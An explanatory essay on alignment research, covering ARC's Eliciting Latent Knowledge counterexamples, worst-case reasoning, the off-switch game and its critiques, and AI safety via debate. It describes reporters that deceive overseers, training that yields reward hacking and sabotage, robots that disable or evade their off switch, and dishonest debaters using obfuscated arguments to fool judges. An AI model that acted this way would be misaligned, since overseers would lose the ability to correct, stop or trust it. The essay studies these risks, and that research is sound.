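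The counterexample is that the assistants may need far more computing power than the predictor to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. The assistants have to learn by steps that people can follow. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins could take much less computing power to train than one that also explains why each protein folds as it does. If the builder doesn't have enough computing power for the assistants to catch up, the predictor will still represent things that people don't understand. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans will then pass its training but miss any trick that relies on those things.

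The builder next proposes searching directly for the picture of the world that would most improve human predictions, and having people adopt it. The breaker answers that the best picture might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", in which case the people who adopted it couldn't answer the question either.

Christiano and colleagues then try changing the training procedure to penalise the simulator, for example by penalising a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's calculation. The translator needs only the part of the calculation about the diamond, while the simulator needs the finished video, which comes later. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera so that no one could notice a theft, and will then steal the diamond only if it is safe. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled but what will happen to the diamond isn't,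 so a bad reporter can answer sooner than a good one.

No proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" works in the worst case, although some of the later counterexamples are shaky. The report calls one of its own arguments "very far from watertight". Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and 25% that major progress would come within a year.

Each of these rounds identifies an assumption that a developer would be relying on, though none gives the probability that a real reporter would mislead anyone. A developer who uses the first strategy, for instance, needs a reason to think that training favours translators over simulators, and can look for one.

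### Six reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, thought that his colleagues were conflating several reasons for making pessimistic assumptions. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) tries to separate these reasons and gives different replies to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
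|---|---|
| Something is searching for a way to beat you. | It would be a strange accident, but a powerful search is looking for exactly this. A critic has to show that there is no such search, or that it has nothing it could find. |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad. | It isn't far-fetched. The two sides should argue about how common the bad outcomes are. |
| You want a solution that works in every case. | It may be unlikely, but a solution to the hard case will cover the easier ones, and nobody has shown that the hard case is impossible. |
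| Your work would make the most difference if things were worse than you expect. | It is unlikely, but it is where the work does the most good. |
| Many unlikely events could each ruin the outcome. | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with the rest. |

The sixth reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. Shlegeris gives no reply to this reason, but the natural reply is to point to how similar projects turned out.

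The first two reasons are claims that things will go badly, so evidence that things will go well counts against them. The next three are mainly about where to direct effort, and someone can accept them and still think the scenario is improbable. For example, cryptographers design codes on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this, but a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure against an eavesdropper who reads only some messages. Christiano's method relies on the same reasoning.

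The fourth reason assumes that the chance p of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work does roughly 25 times as much good at 50%. Someone who thinks disaster is only 10% likely should therefore plan for a world worse than the one they expect. But if they think it is 90% likely, they should plan for a better one, so the argument gives them a reason not to assume the worst.

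The fifth is about how small risks add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI system's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%.

### An adversary and an accident

Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had confused the first two reasons himself. Suppose an AI system could propose a million plans, exactly one of which would get past the human reviewers and cause a catastrophe. If the system picked a plan at random, the risk would be one in a million. A misaligned system that was good at planning would look for that one plan, so the plan's rarity would offer little protection. Blocking some of the ways past the reviewers would also achieve little, because the system could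 use the others.

Gradient descent selects for networks that score well, not for dangerous ones, though some networks that score well may be dangerous. The risk depends on how common those are among the networks it might find. If half are safe, Shlegeris says, the chance of getting a safe one is 50%. A technique that made dangerous networks rarer would be progress, even if a few remained.

The SmartVault involves both kinds of risk. The system searches for actions that produce attractive videos, so if there is a way to fake the diamond, the search may well find it. It is therefore a weak objection that such an elaborate trick is improbable. The reporter, by contrast, comes from training that nobody has aimed at deception, so it makes sense to ask how likely that training is to produce a human simulator. ARC left this question open because it wanted a solution that didn't depend on the answer.

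The distinction becomes less clear when developers train a system not to repeat behaviour they have caught. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) warns that this could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. Training would then favour concealment, even though no one intended it to.

There is also some evidence that training can go wrong without an adversary. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, misalignment, including attempts at sabotage, rose on every evaluation. The experiment shows that such training can cause wider misalignment, but not how often it would do so if researchers hadn't told the model about the cheats.

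### One speculative danger after another

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) recommends the game for alignment research in general. He treats it as cooperative, with the builder and the breaker guarding against different mistakes. He also thinks people misread the breaker's statements as predictions. For example, alignment researchers often discuss "wireheading", in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, and a newcomer might think they expect it to happen. They mean that reward alone can't rule it out, since a system that wants reward and a system that wants what the reward stands for may behave identically in training.

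In Demski's version of the game, the builder doesn't have to assume the worst and can argue that a plan will probably work. Both sides then have to consider how likely a counterexample is. If a plan needs at least one of ten coin tosses to come up heads, it fails about one time in a thousand, which may be too often if human survival is at stake. With a billion coins, the risk is negligible.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the game encourages researchers to "repeatedly condition on speculative dangers" until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted set of possible solutions. Suppose a network has learned by imitating people, and its trainers now reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker points out that it might learn to pursue the reward instead of the diamond. Turner guessed that a network at this stage wouldn't represent its own training in much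 detail, so the reward would strengthen its concept of a diamond. He accepted that he might be wrong, but complained that researchers hear the breaker's point, conclude that simple training won't work, and start designing something complicated instead of finding out which training conditions would create the danger.

A researcher might give up five approaches in turn, each because of a danger with a 30% chance of being real. If the dangers are independent, the chance that all five are real is only about 0.24%. Otherwise, at least one of the abandoned approaches would have escaped the danger that ruled it out. This challenges the relevance of the counterexamples, which may be sound about the worst case, but which the researcher is using to decide what to work on in the actual world.

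Demski answered that the builder can dispute a counterexample, using arguments like Turner's if needed, and that a researcher who gets stuck should go back to approaches that had looked unpromising. If the breaker uncovers an assumption that an experiment could check, the builder can run the experiment next. Turner thought that a game played this way could be productive. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and he agreed that most of his point was that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty.

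They still disagreed about how much experiments can settle. Demski doubted that tests on today's networks reveal much about far more capable ones, and compared this to guessing at the landscape beyond the next hill by checking only the near side. He also suspected that a large enough network would contain, from the start, some part that models the training process, which ordinary training might then strengthen. Turner pointed out that the same objection would apply equally to every way of scoring a network. He didn't count this against the argument, but he doubted that Demski believed it. He rejected the argument partly because it singled out one possibility, when the early steps of training could strengthen a huge range of motives.

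### From the vault to the network's insides

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from 2024, describes most of the strategies in the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report as alternatives that the group is "no longer pursuing". In late 2022, ARC had returned to the vault example in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, hoping to work out why a predictor normally expects to see the diamond and to raise an alarm when the same prediction came about for a different reason. By June 2026 this work was also mostly "on the back burner", according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which adds that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

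The group now works mainly on an earlier step, explaining how a network produces its behaviour in enough detail for a computer to predict that behaviour without relying on test runs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so testers would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to measure it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the chance of each condition separately, using about three million inputs in total. Developers could then train a model to reduce the estimated risk without waiting for a catastrophe to show up in a test.

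ARC has made progress but is still far from that goal. In June 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reported that ARC's methods beat random testing on networks with wide layers but broke down as the number of layers grew. *AlgZoo* discusses three networks from a collection in which each has fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers, compared with trillions in leading models. ARC fully understood the smallest of the three but not the largest.

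David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to doubt that the plan could succeed. One problem he raises in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some regularities have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how the world happens to be. If the method allows this as a brute fact, it might also allow "the model always behaves nicely when asked", even though the model may be behaving nicely in order to deceive. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and allows brute facts only about data from outside. ARC also prefers the simplest sufficient facts, and a fact about everything a model does is about as complicated as the model. He called the new answers bolder and easier to prove wrong. ARC has not yet tested them on a large network.

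Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, and his case for its work now relies on probabilities. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. This argument is closer to Shlegeris's fourth reason than to his third. Giving figures also makes Christiano's position easier to attack, because critics can dispute them. He himself raises one of the main objections to the project, that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, with the danger coming from developers who apply them badly.

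His estimate also bears on Turner's objection. The 0.24% in the example above was calculated as if the five dangers were independent. Christiano expects failures to happen together, because if very capable models learn to seek good scores no matter how people train them, every method that works by adjusting the training will fail at once.

Turner's challenge did not rule out the human simulator as a counterexample, since he never claimed it was impossible. But it led Demski to state clearly that running an experiment is a legitimate move in the game, and it narrowed their dispute to what people can learn about later networks from experiments on present ones.

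## The off-switch game: a rational human and a correct prior

The Alignment Research Center assumes the worst about anything it can't control. By contrast, the best-known theorem about switching off an AI system makes nearly the most favourable assumptions possible. It assumes that the human never makes a mistake and that the robot has sound beliefs about what that human might want, and critics have attacked both assumptions.

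The theorem responds to the worry that a machine will protect itself even if nobody programs it to. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same goes for almost any fixed goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a particular human, but which isn't sure what that is.

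### Why the robot asks first

In the game, the robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human, who knows what U is. The robot has only a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible values of U before it learns anything from the human. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
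- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot picks the choice with the highest expected value, meaning the average over the possible values of U, weighted by their probabilities. Acting has expected value E[U] and switching itself off has value 0, so without the human the robot can get max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring has expected value E[max(U, 0)].

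The value of max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Therefore E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), and deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's answer could then change what happens.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision is useful information, not because it fears the switch or has a special rule about obeying it.

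### "But people aren't rational"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start by assuming a rational human but drop that assumption halfway through their paper, so they already consider most people's first objection, that humans make mistakes. Their example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. Musgrave would call the rational human a heuristic assumption, a simplification for the first step.

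If the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, the robot in the example misses some good actions and takes some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This equals 2, the value of acting, when e is 0.4, so deferring to a human who is wrong a third of the time is still better than acting. At e = 0.5, the human's answers are no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1.

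When the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot leans towards acting, it does better to defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The threshold here is 0.4 because the robot's best guess, that the action is good, has a 40% chance of being wrong.

A constant error rate is crude, since people usually take more care over important decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a "noisily rational" human, who errs more often when less is at stake. With one setting of their model, the human gets a ±10 decision wrong about 0.7% of the time and a ±1 decision wrong about 38% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

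σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the utility that would be lost if these overrulings were random. The first term is the value of the information in them, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human responds to U.

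The objection that humans aren't rational is therefore true, but it does little by itself to weaken the argument. A critic would also have to show that people are wrong more often than the robot, and if they are, it's not obvious that the robot should obey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect human can serve that human better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but not a child who has switched on manual driving by accident.

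### A robot that is sure and wrong

The more damaging objection came from Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the designers have made a mistake in the robot's beliefs about what humans want. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which a robot learns a human's goals by watching and interacting with them.)

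Suppose a programming error makes the robot assign a probability of 0.999, instead of 0.6, to the same action being worth +10. The human errs only 1% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.98 and deferring 9.89, so it acts. Under the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.9.

| Robot's probability of +10 | Human error rate | Acting, as the robot sees it | Deferring, as the robot sees it | Robot's choice |
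|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Defers |
| 0.6 | 1% | 2 | 5.9 | Defers |
| 0.999 | 0 | 9.98 | 9.99 | Defers |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9.98 | 9.89 | Acts |

Neither flaw alone is enough to change the robot's choice here. The overconfident robot still defers to a perfect human, though only by a small margin, and the robot with a correct prior defers to a human who makes occasional mistakes. But an overconfident robot will attribute nearly all disagreement to human error.

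Carey's own example is worse, because in it the human's orders can't change the robot's decision. The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble. The gamble is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and the human knows which. In one robot in ten, a sign error has turned the −50 into +54. That robot always gambles, since both values it considers possible are higher than 1. The disaster happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 points per game, more than the 2 points the human can win at best. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to shut down when the button is pressed.

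Carey then hard-wires the button so that the robot must shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe option and shut down any robot that gambles instead, for an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot can find a way to gamble that avoids the button, the result is disastrous again.

Carey accepts that the theorem applies if the prior and the rest of the robot's model contain no errors, but he objects that people want an off switch for when something has gone wrong. Suppose one robot in ten is faulty, and operators have reason to try to switch off half of the faulty robots and 1% of the sound ones. About 85% of the robots they try to switch off will then be faulty, so the theorem may fail for most of those robots even if it holds for most robots overall.

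One reply is that any safety mechanism fails if somebody builds it badly. Carey agrees that some part of the system has to work, but he would rather rely on a small shutdown module that engineers can check line by line than on a complete and correct account of human preferences. He doesn't show how to stop a robot from avoiding the module. MIRI's announcement of his work, *New paper*, concludes more modestly that a system that learns its goals still needs other safeguards.

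Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, but they left the study of errors in its model for later work. They also explained that designers can't simply make every robot very unsure, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't choose a good action to propose. A few months before Carey's paper, Milli and colleagues simulated robots with faulty models of human preferences. Robots that overlooked some of the things the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots that considered everything the human cared about, plus some irrelevant things, were more obedient and still did better than robots that followed every order.

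Milli and colleagues proposed a test for such faults. The robot obeys for a trial period of ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey gave a counterexample in which the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It therefore sees the human choose the same action every time, predicts that choice perfectly and passes the test, then takes the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore the order to shut down forever after.

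The mistake can also be in how the robot hears the answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines a robot assistant called Rob that is fairly sure Alice will like an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking her first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her answer. If it expects to do so 2% of the time, asking is worth only about 39.7, so it books without asking.

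Neth also questions whether the robot would accept the information. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Some respectable theories of decision-making give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one of them may turn down free information because it might be misleading. An agent that has some doubt about its ability to update correctly may do the same, and any physical machine probably should have some doubt.

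### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The game lasts one round, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI turned this into a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can about the human's preferences, it no longer has that reason to defer, and a capable robot can predict this. In the example, suppose the robot could disable the switch and watch the human until it knew U. This would be worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth only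 5, so the robot disables the switch.

Losing the switch might be fine if the robot really does learn U, because the human then gets a robot that does what they want. The danger is that its way of learning is faulty, and more evidence only makes it surer of the wrong thing. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI system that has somehow come to want a universe full of paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, and once they tell it, it has no further use for them.

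Alexander's post includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thought the paperclip story depended on a prior that gave no probability to what people actually want, and that no designer should use such a prior. He also said that "do nothing and keep watching" is itself an action, so unless the robot is certain that waiting is harmless, it should propose waiting to the human too, and let them say no. He didn't think the robot had to be perfect, because people would probably be far better off with it than without it even if its final estimate of their preferences led to only 99.9% of what they could have had.

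Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops asking long before it is certain, once more evidence isn't worth collecting. He expects that under any learning rule people currently know how to write, what the robot has learned by then would be so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. The robot wouldn't let anyone fix a rule that was missing one line, and a perfect rule would make the off switch unnecessary.

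Alexander concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Carey raises the same question, but here the robot has more time to become confident. Russell and Yudkowsky also seem to have different errors in mind. Russell's 0.1% is a loss in how well things turn out for people, so it is small by definition. Yudkowsky is talking about small mistakes in a learning rule, which could lead to enormous losses. The off-switch theorem does not address how large a loss such mistakes would produce, which matters a great deal here.

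### Facts that only the robot knows

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a robot that has correct beliefs and shares the human's goal.

In the main example, the human wants to delete some files and the robot has a piece of code that might do it. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

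| Computer | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is worth 7/4 on average, more than any other policy, so the robot is right to bypass the human on legacy code even though the human is rational.

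The robot may defer less when the human has more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the full number, the robot asks about only one of the two kinds of code, though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the two communicate can also reduce deference. In some games, a robot that always defers will hardly ever do so once it can send one more message.

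But the problem disappears if the robot can tell the human everything it has seen. In the file example, a robot that reported which kind of code it had and always asked would earn 2, more than the 7/4 it gets by sometimes acting without asking. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can communicate all its observations, or if the human already knows them, at least one optimal policy has the robot always defer. The problem arises when the robot has information it can't communicate, which is also the problem with the SmartVault's predictor.

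Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be a problem even when the robot does so only if this is better for the human, because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about. A robot that maximises those payoffs perfectly can still do something its owner would have wanted to stop. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like their examples arise in the real world.

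### What the proof still supports

These critics showed that people can't rely on the proof's conclusion in many of the situations where they would want to, though none of them found a mistake in the proof itself. The theorem is that a robot like this has a reason to let a rational human switch it off. People would like it to mean that the robot will let us stop it when it is about to do something terrible. For that claim, the correct prior is a domain assumption, and it fails for exactly the robots that Carey worries about. Carey and the work on partial observability both challenge the theorem's relevance. Yudkowsky's objection is partly the same, but he also doubts that anyone can write a prior good enough for the theorem to be useful.

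The theorem also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting an AI system to do this "a difficult open problem". Alexander's post similarly argues that the way developers train neural networks has no obvious place to put "be unsure what people want, and find out". Russell objected that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. But today's leading models are based on deep learning, so for now this seriously limits how far the result applies.

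Some people still use the theorem to argue for optimism. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites it against theorems that predict capable agents will resist shutdown. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply. Thorstad says pessimists would have to argue that AI systems will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it. Carey's faulty robot proves that a system confused in the first way is possible, but not that developers are likely to build one.

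Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already worked out how irrational the human could be before their result failed, so pointing out that people are irrational changed little. Carey's challenge left the theorem true but weakened the case for relying on it in place of a separate off switch. Later papers such as *The Veto Variable* (2026) state that the result requires both a sufficiently rational human and a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty. Others, including Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), have begun looking for designs that accept shutdown without needing the robot to be unsure of what people want.

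## AI safety via debate: an assumption attacked and replaced

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the robot's action is worth, but people who supervise very capable AI systems often won't know this about a plan or an answer, because they can't follow the reasoning behind it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They supported the idea with a theorem that assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Two years later, Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes found that debate could fail badly without that assumption, and researchers have been looking for one to replace it ever since.

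### Alaska or Bali

In the simplest version, two debaters each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali, and the judge has to assess only the point where that argument ends.

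Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win a debate.

Their theorem comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. By itself, H can answer only fairly easy questions. With one AI system to propose solutions, H can also deal with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can win on question q if

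∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x such that, for every reply y Bob makes, H sides with Alice. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions can have more rounds, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>30</sup>, which is about a billion. The judge can do sums and test one number at a time to see if it is prime. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

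This result takes several things for granted:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, so he needs to know the right count himself.
- They play perfectly, so training must have found the best possible strategy for each side.
- The judge is a reliable program that can't be tired, biased or charmed.

Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and said that whether debate works in practice depends partly on facts about people. Objecting that no computer has unlimited power would therefore have been pointless. Musgrave would call unlimited power a heuristic assumption, which should be tested by asking whether the result holds without it.

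### One false step in a thousand

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates held in 2020, mainly on physics questions, in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their words meant partway through. New rules addressed both tactics. One rule for AI debaters, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. An opponent that relies on two meanings of a word will then tend to contradict itself.

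But one dishonest tactic survived all the new rules. Suppose Alice has to defend a false answer.

1. She picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.
2. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer.
3. She defends that claim in the same way, and keeps going until she has a long argument. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know which.
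4. Bob knows by another route that her answer is wrong, so he knows there must be a false step. He doesn't know which it is either.
5. All he can honestly tell the judge is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. If Bob knew where the mistake was, he could lead the judge to it in ten rounds by halving the argument each time, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Otherwise he has to guess which half to attack, and he will guess right all ten times in only about one debate in a thousand. Spot checks hardly help, because ten steps chosen at random will all be correct 99% of the time.

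The judge can't just side with whoever doubts a long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Suppose Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps of her argument are true, but a dishonest Bob insists that one is false. If the judge starts out thinking Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right, checking ten random steps and finding them correct should raise the judge's estimate that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. Even 500 correct steps would raise it to just 67%.

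Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find factors is therefore weak evidence that there are none. But they found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments, and they constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

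### Why this was more than a quibble

The objection is to the assumption of unlimited computing power, which nobody had believed. Barnes and Christiano had hoped for something weaker, that a capable debater would have compact ways of thinking about a problem and could use them to find the flaws in an argument far too long to write out. This turned out to be too optimistic. An expert may know an answer from long experience, but an argument that a layperson can follow goes through hundreds of steps the expert never took, and knowing the answer doesn't tell the expert which step is wrong.

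Training stronger debaters wouldn't obviously help, since the dishonest one would get stronger too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters had enough computing power to verify, which falls far short of PSPACE. If the debaters can check every step, they could also write out the whole argument and let a program trained to imitate a human look for mistakes.

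This mainly challenges the theorem's relevance, because the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to any debater that people can build. It is also evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computing power. The new finding was that dishonest people could often create this situation in ordinary language, so the danger was more than a worst-case story of the kind Christiano collects. However, the evidence came from a small group of human debaters, not from AI systems trained to win.

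Barnes and Christiano thought two kinds of argument were still safe, those small enough for someone to check in full and those so robust that the conclusion can be false only if many steps are. For example, if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to be false, ten random checks of an argument with a false conclusion would find a false step about 65% of the time or more. Later researchers based a repair to debate on each kind.

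### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

Everyone agrees beforehand on a procedure for reaching the answer, such as a set of instructions for checking a legal contract. Some steps need human judgement. Alice follows the procedure and records every step. Bob follows it too and points out any step where his result differs from hers, and the judge checks only that step. In the earlier example, Bob would work through all 1,000 steps to find the false one, and the judge would check only that one. Because the procedure is fixed, Alice can't hide a mistake in an obscure argument of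 her own.

The new condition is that the answer has a supporting argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and that the debaters can write out completely. Under this condition, the honest debater has the resources to win, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the argument's length.

Because human judgement also varies, the theorem requires a second condition. If people became slightly more or less likely to say yes to each question, the chance of a final yes must change by at most K times as much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the rules for this case. The judge settles a disputed step by sampling it 192d² log 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. Under the theorem, this number doesn't grow with the argument, but it is on the order of ten million human judgements even if K is only 1.

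Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. A system that writes software, for example, would have to explain in full how and why every piece of its code works.

### Admitting uncertainty

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to examining only part of an argument, but made Bob's job easier by asking him to give reasonable odds instead of finding the mistake.

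Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. They then debate that subclaim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge.

Suppose Alice arranges her 1,000 steps as ten groups, each made up of ten smaller groups of ten steps. Bob says one of the large groups contains a mistake, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being sound. If Alice picks a group at random and says 90% is too low, nine times out of ten she gains 10 points, and one time in ten she loses 90, so on average she gains nothing. By the third round, Bob gives each single step a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice still can't improve on his estimates. Her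 obfuscated argument no longer works, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

But a dishonest Bob could give the same odds when all 1,000 steps are true. An honest Alice would know that his figures were too low, but each would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she would earn almost nothing for saying so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition they call stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

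A chain of 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. By contrast, suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds do. The answer would change only if a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) were wrong, so ρ is 4.

An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument. An honest Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, at least on average across many questions. When Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true, which makes the method less useful but doesn't cause it to endorse falsehoods.

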